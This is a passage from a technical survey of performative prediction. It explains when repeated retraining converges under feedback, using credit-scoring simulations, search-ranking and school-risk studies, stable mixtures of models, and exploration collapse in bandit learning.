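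A penalty on large parameters adds the missing curvature. If the developer adds γθ²/2 to the loss, each round of retraining multiplies θ by −ε/γ. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, the sequence is 1, −0.5, 0.25 and so on to 0. With a weaker penalty of γ = 0.05, the multiplier is −2 and the flipping returns. The penalty doesn't move the stable point in this example, because that point is already 0. In an ordinary problem, it would pull the model away from the best fit to its data.

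Perdomo and colleagues construct similar failures for the other assumptions. If a strongly convex loss has a kink, where its slope jumps, retraining can alternate between 2 and −1/(2ε). The case b = 1 shows that there may be no stable point once ε reaches γ/β. These examples prove that the theorem would be false if any one of its conditions were dropped, but many loops that break a condition may still converge.

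### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested repeated retraining on a public credit dataset from Kaggle, a data competition website. They used data on 18,357 borrowers, about 45% of whom had defaulted, with ten features for each. Simulated applicants could change three of these features: their number of open credit lines, how much of their credit they were using, and their number of real estate loans. These changes did not affect whether an applicant would default.

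The bank in the simulation used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, with a quadratic penalty to make the loss strongly convex. Applicants wanted a low predicted risk, but changing their features took effort that grew with the square of the change. Their best response was to move each alterable feature by −ε times the model's weight on it, where a larger ε means that features are easier to alter. For example, if the model's weight on open credit lines was 0.5 and ε was 0.1, every applicant reduced that feature by 0.05 standard deviations.

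The penalty made γ about 0.054, and β was at least 2, so the theorem required ε to be below about 0.027. The team tried values of ε up to at least 80, and only 0.01 met this condition. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. In a reduced version with two features, a large ε made the model oscillate. The team also ran repeated gradient descent, which takes only one gradient step per deployment. It converged at small values of ε, but more slowly than full retraining, and none of these runs met the stricter condition under which the original paper had guaranteed convergence.

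The theorem's threshold is very conservative. When Mendler-Dünner and colleagues later used the same simulator, they put the threshold at about 0.01, yet at ε = 100 they still found a stable point by retraining until the model stopped changing. This is partly because γ counts only the curvature that the penalty supplies regardless of the data, and real borrowers' records add more. A ratio above 1 is therefore poor evidence that a particular loop will fail to converge. But the simulation is also an easier case than real lending. All applicants respond at once and by the same rule, and because their outcomes never change, the experiment does not test a loop like the surcharge.

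### Learning from one case at a time

The theorem assumes that the developer sees the whole distribution after each deployment, which would take infinitely many cases. Perdomo and colleagues extended it to finite samples, but the number of cases needed per round grows exponentially with the number of features. If each record contains 11 numbers, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of cases needed by about 2,000. The finite-sample guarantee also requires ε to be below half the usual threshold.

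Mendler-Dünner and colleagues removed the exponential growth by analysing gradient steps on single cases. They also proved that γ/β is the exact threshold for repeated gradient descent to converge, whereas earlier proofs had required weaker feedback than for full retraining. A developer who updates a model one case at a time must also decide when to deploy the updates. In what they call greedy deployment, the developer updates the model after every case and deploys each update immediately. In lazy deployment, the developer keeps the live model fixed while a copy learns from many cases, then replaces it with the copy.

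Both methods converge if ε is below γ/β. Under greedy deployment, the average squared distance to the stable model shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of cases. This is the usual rate for learning from a fixed distribution. But the feedback lowers the effective curvature from γ to γ − εβ, and the error bound grows with the inverse square of the effective curvature. If β and γ are both 1, a sensitivity ε of 0.9 lowers the effective curvature to 0.1, so greedy deployment may need 100 times as many cases as it would without feedback.

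Lazy deployment avoids this weakening because the data do not shift while the copy learns. It also requires fewer changes to the live system. To divide the squared error by 100, greedy deployment needs about 100 times as many cases and 100 times as many deployments. Lazy deployment needs only about 10 times as many deployments if the number of cases per deployment grows as the square of the round number, but it then needs roughly 1,000 times as many cases. This trade-off may suit a bank, which could hardly change its terms after every applicant.

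In experiments, greedy deployment was better when feedback was weak, and lazy deployment was better when it was strong. The team found this first when estimating the mean of a bell-shaped distribution that moved with the published estimate, and again in the credit simulator. In the simulator, greedy deployment was better at ε = 0.001, and lazy deployment was much better at ε = 100, where it improved further if the developer waited longer between deployments. Both methods assume that people react fully to a new model before the next case arrives. The section on recommender systems covers populations that carry over effects from earlier models.

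### Neural networks

A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters, and many different parameter settings can give identical predictions, so the theorem does not apply to most modern models. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) avoid the problem by measuring changes in predictions instead of parameters. This makes sense because applicants react to their scores, not to the weights that produced them. Squared error is also strongly convex in the prediction, even when it is not convex in the parameters.

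Their condition for convergence is √(Cε)·M/γ < 1, where γ is the curvature of the loss in the prediction and M is the loss's steepest slope. C limits how much rarer a deployment can make any kind of case than it was before there was a model, which is a form of coverage.

The sensitivity ε now uses the chi-squared divergence, which compares how often each kind of case occurs in two distributions and is stricter than the earth mover's distance. If one deployment produces cases that another would never produce, the divergence can be infinite even if those cases differ only slightly from the old ones. The earlier credit simulation breaks the condition in this way because it moves each of its 18,357 applicants to a new point. A small sensitivity in earth mover's terms would not be enough to guarantee convergence here, because Mofakhami and colleagues construct a problem in which retraining alternates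 between two models forever, however small that sensitivity is.

Their proof also assumes that any blend of two available models is itself an available model, which isn't guaranteed for a network of fixed size. For such networks, they prove a weaker result for squared error. If the ratio is below one half, retraining reaches a neighbourhood of the stable predictions, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on how well the network can approximate the best predictor.

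They also tested a small two-layer network on the same credit data, using a different model of behaviour in which each applicant redraws the alterable features at random with a probability equal to the predicted risk plus a constant δ. Under this model, the weaker result guarantees convergence if δ is above 0.67. They tried δ = 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Retraining converged at 0.7 and 0.9, as predicted, including with larger networks. The guarantee does not cover 0.1 and 0.4.

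This is progress on the loss, but the guarantee covers only loops in which the model has little influence. At δ = 0.9, every applicant has at least a 90% chance of redrawing regardless of what the model predicts, so the prediction can change that chance by at most ten percentage points, compared with thirty at δ = 0.7.

### Reusing data from earlier rounds

Plain retraining uses only the newest data. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) studies what a developer gains by training on a weighted mixture of data from several rounds. The mixture does not change which models are stable, because at a stable point every recent round has the same data distribution.

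In the prediction-based setting, they first removed C from the condition by measuring changes in predictions on the deployed model's data. They then state that averaging the two latest rounds raises the permitted ratio from 1 to about 1.155, provided that deployments barely change how often each kind of case occurs. In a credit simulation with redrawn features, they measured how much each model's loss changed when applicants reacted to it. Using two rounds instead of one nearly halved this change, especially early on, and using four reduced it further. Using half of all past rounds gave almost the same result as using all of them, and each added round increased memory use and computing time.

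The one-number example suggests the gain depends on the direction of the feedback. At b = −1, plain retraining alternates between 0 and 1. If the developer averages the last two rounds, the average cancels much of the overshoot, and the predictions (0, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.63, 0.56 and so on) converge to 0.5. At b = 0.9 there is no overshoot to cancel, so old data only slow convergence, and the remaining distance shrinks by about 7% per round instead of 10%. The credit simulation probably overshoots too. When the model relies on alterable features, applicants with bad values redraw them, the features become less informative, and the next model relies on them less. The figure of 1.155 is the same for both directions, so it warrants some caution as a general rule. A bank with a self-fulfilling surcharge might do better with fresh data alone.

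Khorsandi and colleagues also proved that, under the original assumptions of Perdomo and colleagues, no weighting of past rounds can guarantee a ratio below half of εβ/γ. Their proof uses a problem with many parameters in which each round of retraining reveals only one more parameter, so older data cannot help the developer guess the rest.

### When nobody knows the sensitivity

All of these guarantees depend on ε, which a developer rarely knows. Its definition covers every pair of models, including those nobody will deploy. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026) note in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* that the distribution map itself is typically unknown.

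The structure of a decision sometimes limits the sensitivity. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, consider a bank that lends to everyone above a cutoff score between 0 and 1. Moving the cutoff affects only applicants whose scores lie between the old and new values. The sensitivity is therefore at most λB, where λ is how much receiving a loan changes the probability of default and B is the highest density of applicants at any score. If a loan changes that probability by 5 percentage points and no score interval of width 0.01 contains more than 4% of applicants, the bound is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. The bank can calculate B from its records and could estimate λ by approving applicants near the cutoff at random.

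Close to the threshold, a developer needs much more data, even when the bound is known. Mahrous and Di Pietro study prediction sets, which list several possible outcomes and should contain the true one at a chosen rate. To reach a given reliability at the stable model, a developer needs about 4 times as much data at a sensitivity of 0.5 as without feedback, and 100 times as much at 0.9. The bound for greedy deployment grows in the same way. Their analysis of these limits takes the sensitivity as given, so it quantifies the problem but does not remove it.

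Other methods need less knowledge of ε while they run. Lazy deployment, unlike greedy deployment, does not use ε to set the size of its steps. Zhang and colleagues derive confidence intervals for models retrained on finite samples, which show how much of a model's movement could be due to chance. They also assume a form for the distribution map and estimate it from data. But both the proof for lazy deployment and the theory behind the intervals assume that the feedback is weak enough for retraining to contract.

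The retraining history can be used to partly check the condition. Under the theorem's conditions, each change in the model is at most εβ/γ times the previous one. The invented bank's prediction rose by 4 percentage points and then by 1.6, a ratio of 0.4. If a change is larger than the one before it, and sampling noise cannot explain why, the condition has failed. Shrinking changes do not prove that the condition holds, because they involve only the models the bank has tried. If the surcharge rose gently up to a predicted risk of 20% and steeply above that, the bank would see no warning sign while its predictions stayed below 20%.

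## What happens when the model's influence is strong

The guarantees for repeated retraining require the ratio εβ/γ to be below 1. For a single number predicted with squared loss, this means the outcome must move by less than the prediction does. A search experiment and a study of schools give some idea of how strongly people respond to real systems.

### Evidence from search results and schools

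People click most on the first result of a web search, but this could be because search engines put good results first. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) separated the effects of position and quality with a browser extension called Powermeter. Whenever a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension picked an arrangement of the results at random. It might leave the page alone, swap the first result with the second, or swap the first with the third. More than 80 people made about 57,000 searches with it over five months of everyday browsing.

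Swapping the order of search results showed that clicks depend on position as well as on what people want. On Google, a first result lost 42% of its clicks when it moved down one place and more than half when it moved down two. When the team combined demotion with added ads or shopping boxes, the loss was 66%, averaged over searches where Google normally shows such elements. The effect appeared even larger on Bing, but that estimate is less certain because participants used Bing less. The experiment was motivated by a legal dispute over how much such changes matter. In 2017 the European Commission had fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for demoting rival shopping services while displaying its own prominently.

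The experiment did not retrain a ranking model, but its result suggests what careless retraining would do. Suppose a search engine ranked results by raw clicks, and any result got 42% fewer clicks in second place than in first. A result in second place would then overtake the one above it only if it would attract at least 72% more clicks in the same position. (Researchers have developed many ways of correcting click data for position, partly for this reason.)

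In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied a system whose influence was much harder to detect. Since 2012, Wisconsin has estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. The system uses fixed cutoffs to convert this score into a risk category, and the state advises schools to attend first to pupils labelled high-risk. Regression discontinuity compares pupils just on either side of a cutoff. Their scores are nearly identical but their labels differ, so a difference in their graduation rates is probably an effect of the label.

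The data covered more than 200,000 pupils from 2013 to 2021. The high-risk label may have raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2% to 12%, so the label may have had no effect. The scores did sort pupils well. Nearly 97% of pupils in the low-risk category graduated on time, compared with 70% in the high-risk category.

People respond to the two systems in different ways and to different degrees. A search engine can move a result up or down by several places, whereas a Wisconsin pupil either receives the high-risk label or does not. Retraining can fail because outcomes respond too strongly to a prediction, or because they change abruptly when the prediction crosses a cutoff.

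### Retraining when outcomes contain a stable signal

Hardt applies his stable-signal formula to strong feedback, using the example of a video platform that predicts how long visitors will watch a video. Better videos hold attention for longer, which provides the signal s. The platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently, which adds b times the prediction to the watch time. Retraining with squared loss sets the next prediction to the resulting average:

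next prediction = s + b × current prediction

In an invented example, video A has s = 0.10 hours and video B has s = 0.08, so A is better. The platform wrongly starts by predicting 0 for A and 1 for B. Each retraining multiplies B's lead by b and then subtracts 0.02, the difference in quality. If b = 0.9, the lead keeps shrinking, from 1 to 0.88 to 0.77. If b = 1.1, it keeps growing, from 1 to 1.08 to 1.17. The last two columns of the table add a penalty on large predictions, explained below.

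| Retrainings | b = 0.9: A | B | b = 1.1: A | B | b = 1.1 with penalty: A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 2.10 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 1.59 | 3.87 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 15 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 3.18 | 6.72 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 18 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 4.56 | 9.21 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Limit | 1.0 | 0.8 | none | none | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With b = 0.9, A moves ahead at the 18th retraining and stays ahead. The platform started with the order wrong, and most of what it observes comes from feedback, but the small difference in quality affects every round while the initial error keeps fading.

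With b = 1.1, the initial error grows faster than the difference in quality can correct it, and B's lead increases forever. This result depends on the size of the initial error. If B had started only 0.1 ahead, the quality difference would have outweighed the feedback, and A would have taken the lead at the 8th retraining. The dividing line is a lead of 0.2, where the feedback adds exactly the 0.02 that the quality difference removes.

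The formula must eventually fail, because people don't watch one short video for nine hours. For yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks, Hardt applies the same recursion to the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a click to the chance of no click. Log-odds can grow without limit while the probability stays between 0 and 1, so runaway feedback pushes predictions towards certainty.

### Penalties and normalization

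A penalty like the one that stopped the flipping in the previous section also works against strong positive feedback. If the developer adds δ times the squared prediction to the loss, each retraining produces

next prediction = (s + b × current prediction) / (1 + δ)

The penalty reduces the feedback from b to b/(1 + δ), so retraining converges from any starting point if |b| < 1 + δ. With b = 1.1 and δ = 0.3, the effective feedback is about 0.85, and A moves ahead at the 15th retraining. Developers normally use such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise in its training data. Hardt shows that these penalties can also control feedback of any strength. Even if the signal and the feedback vary over time, the effect of the penalized model's starting point still fades, as long as |b| stays below 1 + δ by some fixed margin.

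The penalized predictions are too low, though. The platform ends up predicting 0.5 hours for A, but visitors watch for 0.10 + 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.65 hours. A video platform may accept this because it needs only the order for its ranking, but a bank that understated every borrower's risk would lose money.

A larger penalty works faster but makes the predictions less informative. If δ = 2.2, A takes the lead at the 5th retraining, but the two predictions settle less than 0.01 apart, so sampling error can more easily hide the difference.

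*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* warns that extra regularization (the general term for such penalties) could eliminate the meaningful stable points of the original problem. That is not a loss in this example, because the stable predictions without the penalty at b = 1.1 are −1 for A and −0.8 for B. Watch times can't be negative, and these predictions also put A and B in the wrong order. But the warning applies when the original stable point is sensible and a developer wants its actual values.

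When only the order matters, the developer can normalize the predictions instead. After each retraining, the developer multiplies all predictions by a common factor so that their squares add up to 1, then deploys them. This keeps the ratios between predictions and stops the feedback from growing, because the deployed predictions never get larger overall. The predictions for two items, A and B, can be drawn as an arrow from the origin, with A's prediction on one axis and B's on the other. Normalization fixes the arrow's length, and retraining turns it towards the arrow for the stable signals.

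The signal's arrow has length a, which is about 0.128 for the two videos. Hardt proved that each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle between the arrows by at most b/(a + b). This factor is below 1 for any positive b, so the deployed predictions converge to the direction of the signal unless they start in exactly the opposite direction. At b = 1.1, A overtakes B at the 20th retraining. At b = 10, the theorem guarantees only that A overtakes B within about 170 retrainings, so a platform that retrains monthly could display the worse video more prominently for up to 14 years.

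Hardt also shows that two retrainings can be enough to calculate the signal directly. At b = 1.1, the platform's first three predictions for B are 1, 1.18 and 1.378. The increases are 0.18 and 0.198, so b = 0.198/0.18 = 1.1, and s = 1.18 − 1.1 × 1 = 0.08. The same calculation gives s = 0.10 for A, so the platform could find the true order after two retrainings, although plain retraining would never find it.

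This calculation is fragile. If the third prediction for B were 1.368, an error of less than 1%, the estimated signal would be about 0.14 and B would appear to be the better video. The method also fails if the signal or the feedback changes between rounds, because the changes in the predictions then no longer isolate b.

### Does retraining find the better item?

Hardt concludes from these results that if a click is 90% the model's display ranking and 10% item quality, repeated optimization will "settle on item quality eventually." The two videos behave this way at b = 0.9, but the conclusion depends on how feedback differs between items and how it reaches them.

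In the example, both videos had the same b. Suppose instead that b is 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, perhaps because B has a striking thumbnail that works best in a prominent position. Each video settles at s/(1 − b), which is 0.10/0.5 = 0.2 for A and 0.08/0.2 = 0.4 for B. The loop converges from every starting point and both predictions are correct, but B wrongly ranks above A. Retraining would move B ahead even if A started ahead.

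Hardt also covers this case and notes that the stable predictions need not be proportional to the signal. A large enough penalty (δ > 1 in this example) restores the order, because it suppresses feedback and leaves the signal as the main difference between the items. A developer who knew only that retraining converged would see no reason to add such a penalty. Normalization would make the ranking worse, with B's prediction settling at almost four times A's. Hardt extends the normalization theorem to unequal feedback only under conditions on how the feedback aligns with the signal, and this example violates them.

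In the formula, a video's watch time rises in proportion to its prediction, but on an actual results page the benefit may depend only on which video comes first. Suppose the top video gains 0.05 hours and the other gains nothing. If B starts on top, visitors watch B for 0.13 hours and A for 0.10, so retraining keeps B on top. If A starts on top, they watch A for 0.15 hours and B for 0.08, so A stays on top. Both orders are stable, so the platform keeps whichever one it started with. If it wrongly started with B on top, the error persists even though feedback adds less to B's watch time than quality does. Position mattered a great deal in the search experiment, so this rank-based model may describe a results page better than the proportional one.

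The theorems also assume unlimited data in every round and a model flexible enough to learn the average outcome for each kind of item. Under these assumptions, Hardt allows deployment to change how often each kind of item appears in any way, because more examples of B do not alter the best prediction for A. If the model is too simple to fit every item, it may have to trade errors on A against errors on B, and then their frequencies matter. The theorems also need coverage, because a platform that never shows A cannot learn how good it is. The next section examines this problem.

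The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the 90/10 example suggests. Retraining can recover a weak signal despite strong feedback if the feedback affects all items equally and smoothly, and the platform keeps observing all of them. If the feedback differs between items, the ranking can stabilize with the wrong item on top.

### When no single model is stable

In the video example at b = 1.1, a stable prediction existed but retraining moved away from it. With cutoffs, there may be no stable prediction. Suppose that among pupils of a certain type, 76% graduate on time without help and 81% with it, and schools help anyone whose predicted chance is below 78%. If the model predicts 76%, the pupils get help and 81% graduate on time. After retraining, the model predicts 81%, so they get no help and 76% graduate on time. No prediction is stable in this case. Help raises the graduation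 rate by only five percentage points, so the model's influence need not be large to cause this problem.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) uses a simpler example from the original paper by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues. The model is a single number θ between 0 and 1. If θ is at most ½, the outcome is 1, and if θ is above ½, the outcome is 0. With squared loss, retraining on the latest outcome makes θ alternate between 0 and 1 forever. The model with the lowest performative risk is θ = ½, but it is not stable because the outcome under it is 1, so retraining moves θ to 1.

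Farina and Perdomo conclude that the distribution map is discontinuous whenever people act on a cutoff, and they cite the Wisconsin study as evidence of such a jump. But that study could not rule out an effect of zero. Even if there is a jump for each pupil, there may not be one for the population if scores are well spread out, as in Mahrous and Di Pietro's example of a lending cutoff. Discontinuity is a more serious problem when many cases have the same score, or when a flexible model learns the graduation rate of each type of pupil separately.

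Even when stable models exist, they may be too hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* shows that finding them becomes hard once the ratio εβ/γ is slightly above 1. This is true even for simple-looking problems in which the loss is half the squared distance between the parameters and the outcomes, the outcomes are a linear function of the parameters plus a constant, and each parameter must lie between 0 and 1.

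Without those limits, a developer who knew the function could find the stable model by solving linear equations, as in Hardt's analysis. With them, each parameter of a stable model may be at 0, at 1 or in between, so twenty parameters allow 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. The equations for each combination are easy to solve, but no known method always finds the right combination quickly.

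The paper proves that the problem is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Every finite game has one, but researchers know of no efficient method for finding it in general and doubt that one exists. The ratio at which hard cases begin depends on the precision required. With an allowed error of 0.001 on the paper's scale, some problems with a ratio of 1.07 or less are hard. If a larger error is allowed, the hard cases begin at somewhat higher ratios. The paper also gives an efficient method for ratios extremely close to 1.

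Another result in the paper concerns a developer who can learn how people respond only by choosing a model and seeing what retraining produces. For some distribution maps, the number of retrainings this developer needs to find a nearly stable model grows exponentially with the number of parameters, whatever strategy they follow. The result does not depend on unproven assumptions about which problems are computationally hard.

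These are worst-case results that use distribution maps built to encode difficult mathematical problems. They do not imply that a typical lender or video platform would face the same difficulty. In the credit simulation of the previous section, retraining reached a stable point at a sensitivity thousands of times above the level covered by the guarantee. It is still an open question whether stable models are equally hard to find in the usual form of strategic classification, where applicants alter their features to get a better decision.

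### Mixing models

Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles as Perdomo did for forecasts, by drawing a model at random from a mixture for each new case. They call a mixture stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. Each person responds to the prediction they receive from the model drawn for their case, and the developer pools all the resulting data to make this comparison.

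The mixture comes from a no-regret learner. Regret is the difference between the learner's total loss and the total loss the best single model would have had on the same data. The learner is no-regret if this difference, divided by the number of rounds T, shrinks towards zero as T grows. The best single model is easy to identify afterwards, but the learner has to choose a model before each outcome arrives.

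Suppose the learner deploys models θ₁ to θ_T and the developer then draws from them with equal probability. Apart from sampling noise, the mixture's average loss equals the learner's average loss during training, and a rival model's loss on the mixture's data equals its loss on the training data. So no rival can beat the mixture by more than the regret divided by T, which shrinks to zero as T grows.

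The proof holds however strongly or abruptly people respond. No-regret algorithms come from a branch of learning theory in which an opponent may see each model before choosing the data to test it on, and a population that reacts to predictions is no harder to deal with than such an opponent.

Retraining on all past data is a no-regret method if the loss is strongly convex. In the threshold example, it predicts the average of all past outcomes. The two ways of retraining produce these models, starting from 0:

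| Training data | Successive models |
|---|---|
| Latest outcome only | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| All past outcomes | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57 |

When each model is trained on all past outcomes, every second model is exactly ½ and the others approach ½ from above. The outcomes still alternate between 1 and 0, but each new outcome changes the average less than the one before. After 100 rounds, the best single model would beat the mixture by only 0.025 per case on the mixture's own data. The general theorem guarantees that this gap is at most 0.056.

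The models trained on the latest outcome are wrong by 1 every time, so their average loss is 1. Always predicting ½ would have had a loss of 0.25 on the same outcomes, so the regret per round is always at least 0.75. A mixture of these models is not stable either.

Gradient descent also works if the learner makes its steps smaller over time. After T steps, the gap between the mixture and the best alternative shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T if the loss is strongly convex, and 1/√T if it is only convex. The second result covers losses without the curvature that the earlier theorem required, such as the linear loss that made plain retraining jump between −1 and 1.

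The result also extends to several firms whose predictions affect one another's data, such as competing navigation apps. Earlier guarantees for that setting relied on conditions that became harder to meet as the number of firms grew. The new guarantee requires only that each firm run a no-regret learner on its own data.

A developer might have to deploy many models to build a good mixture this way. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, consider a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. They designed a procedure in which the data from each deployment rule out part of the remaining range of parameters. For a model with d parameters and a permitted gap of η, the number of deployments is roughly proportional to d log(1/η). Dividing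 the gap by 10 therefore adds a fixed number of deployments, whereas gradient descent would need 10 or even 100 times as many.

The factor d makes this procedure impractical for large models. A credit model with 11 parameters might need a manageable number of deployments, but a network with a million parameters would need millions. For very small gaps, Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. The procedure also requires the loss to be convex in the parameters, which rules out most neural networks.

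If εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of all the models in a mixture from this procedure gives a single stable model. This holds even when the ratio is exactly 1, where plain retraining can fail. The theorem assumes a bounded range of parameters, so it does not contradict the earlier example with b = 1, where each retraining raised the prediction by 1 forever. If predictions could not exceed 10, that loop would stop at 10, which would then be stable.

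### What a stable mixture does not promise

Like a single stable model, a stable mixture can have a high performative risk. In the threshold example, the mixture's models converge to ½, which is also the optimum. But Farina and Perdomo leave open which kinds of feedback make stable solutions optimal in general.

Stability also doesn't mean that the individual predictions are accurate. The mixture in the threshold example has the same weakness as the randomized election forecasts, because the outcome is always 1 under a model at ½ and always 0 under a model just above ½. If the developer retrained on the data from only one of these models, the new model would jump to 0 or 1, and the flipping would start again.

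Choosing a model at random may also be hard to justify to the people affected. If Wisconsin used a mixture, two pupils with identical records could receive different risk labels because the system drew different models for them. That might be acceptable if the models differed little, but near a cutoff even a small difference could decide who gets help.

A stable mixture can also preserve an early mistake. If the video platform with b = 1.1 trains on all past data, its predictions grow much more slowly. After 100 retrainings, B's lead is about 1.5 hours, compared with about 11,000 hours under the formula for plain retraining. The model changes less and less, so its regret per round shrinks towards zero and the mixture gets closer to being stable. But every model in the mixture makes the mistake of ranking B above A. If prominence depends only on which video comes first, a platform that starts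 with B on top reaches a perfectly stable model after one retraining, with B still on top.

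## How a learner stops collecting the data that would correct it

A platform that keeps video B on top still shows video A lower down, so it keeps collecting watch times for both. Many systems collect less data. A hospital that stops using a drug, for example, no longer sees whether patients recover on it. Coverage means that every relevant case or action keeps appearing in the training data. Without it, a learner can reach exploration collapse, where it no longer collects the data that could correct its estimates.

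The no-regret methods in the previous section do not solve this problem, because they require the outcome of every case, whatever the model predicted. A lender sees only the results of the loans it grants. Researchers study this situation as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") and learns about a machine only by playing it.

### Why bad first impressions last

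Experience corrects overestimates more reliably than underestimates. Denrell and March (2001) named this the "hot stove effect" in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will not sit on a cold one either. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) illustrates it with restaurants. A diner who overrates a restaurant after one lucky meal goes back and learns it is worse than they thought, but a diner who underrates it after one bad meal stays away, so nothing corrects the mistake.

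Denrell and March argue that people and organisations can look timid or resistant to change when they are only repeating what has worked. This biases them against risky and new options, whose early results are most likely to look worse than their long-run average. The bias is weaker if the learner adapts slowly, imprecisely or with a poor memory, because a bad result is then less likely to make it stop trying an option. But such a learner also stays longer with options that really are poor.

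The original theory assumed that a learner could stop trying an option after a bad impression. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains even if the learner only tries the option less often. In his example, an option's payoffs have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average is positive but only once more if it is negative. Across many learners, the final averages have a mean of −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative average.

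The bias comes from the weight that the first two results carry in the final average. If they average +1, ten further results with an expected value of zero bring the expected average down to about 0.17. If they average −1, one further result raises it only to −0.67. Denrell's formula gives an average of −0.235 for a learner who drops the option immediately after a bad start, so one extra trial removes about two-fifths of the bias.

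The result holds for any distribution of payoffs, as long as a better start always leads to more trials. It also holds for learners who give recent results more weight. A learner who tries an option more after bad results overrates it instead. Bayesian learners, who combine the evidence with a prior belief and allow for sample size, are right on average across all options. But if their prior and the payoffs follow normal distributions, more than half of them still end up with estimates below the prior average, balanced by a minority with higher estimates.

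Nobody in these examples processes the evidence badly. A model that takes plain averages of such records will inherit the bias even if its training procedure has no flaws. The bias disappears as trials accumulate, so it does lasting damage only if they stop.

### A greedy learner with two options

A greedy learner always chooses the option with the best average so far. Suppose option A succeeds 60% of the time and option B 50%, and the learner has tried each once. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, A failed and B succeeded. In that case, A's average is 0 and B's is 1. B's average will drift down towards 0.5, but it can never reach 0 because the first success stays in the record, so the learner never tries A again.

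The learner can also settle on B, the worse option, if both options fail at first, which again has probability 0.2. The averages are then tied, and a learner that breaks ties at random keeps trying both until one succeeds, then stays with that one forever. B succeeds first about 45% of the time, which adds another 9 percentage points to the chance of settling on B. The learner therefore settles on B in at least 29% of runs, before counting those in which both options start with a success. From then on, it gets one fewer success in every ten cases, on average, than it would with A. Its estimate of B becomes more accurate, but its estimate of A remains 0.

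More initial data can be slow to reduce the risk that the learner abandons the better option. If the learner starts with ten trials of each option, the chance that A fails all ten is only 0.0001, but the learner will also abandon A after a milder run of bad luck if A's average starts below the lowest point that B's average ever reaches. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) analyzes customers who read all earlier reviews and pick whichever of two products looks better, which amounts to a greedy algorithm. When the products are too similar for the initial reviews to separate them reliably, the chance that nobody ever picks the better one again falls no faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of initial reviews per product, so quadrupling the reviews only halves this lower bound.

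Whether a greedy learner can get stuck depends on the information it has about how the options are related. Suppose it is given that the success rates of A and B add up to 110%. Enough trials of B show that B's rate is 50%, so A's must be 60%, and the learner switches to A. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) calls a problem self-identifiable if the true average of each inferior option is enough to show that it is inferior. For problems with finitely many possibilities, the paper shows that this property determines exactly whether the greedy learner can get stuck. When the property holds, the learner's loss per case shrinks to zero.

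All the remaining problems contain what Slivkins and colleagues call a decoy, a false description of the options that makes an inferior one look best and correctly predicts that option's results. In the 60/50 example, one decoy is a world in which A succeeds 40% of the time and B 50%. Results from B alone can never show that this description is false. Slivkins and colleagues proved that a learner that starts with one trial of each option has some chance, possibly very small, of acting on the decoy forever. A decoy resembles a performatively stable model because acting on it produces data that fit it.

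They conclude that greedy learning usually fails. For example, it fails for almost all problems in which the average reward is a linear function of the option's features. Its successes are also less impressive than they look, because nearly any sensible algorithm succeeds in a self-identifiable problem.

### When varied cases do the exploring

Greedy learning is more likely to succeed when the best choice differs from person to person. Suppose a hospital chooses between two drugs, and the better one depends on the patient's age and blood pressure. Even a poor model will usually recommend each drug to some patients, so the hospital keeps collecting data on both.

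*Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) gives a condition, called covariate diversity, for how varied the patients must be for a greedy hospital, which always prescribes the drug it currently estimates is best, to keep learning. Suppose the patients are split by whether a weighted sum of their features is positive or negative. Whatever the weights, the patients on each side must still vary enough to reveal the effect of each feature. If this condition holds, there are two drugs, and the benefit of each is linear in the features, the greedy hospital's total loss grows at the same rate as that of the best exploring algorithms.

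This condition fails if the model has a constant term, as most regression models do, because the hospital might then estimate that one drug is worse by a fixed amount so large that no patient should receive it. With more than two drugs, or without enough diversity, Bastani and colleagues could prove only that a greedy learner succeeds with some probability.

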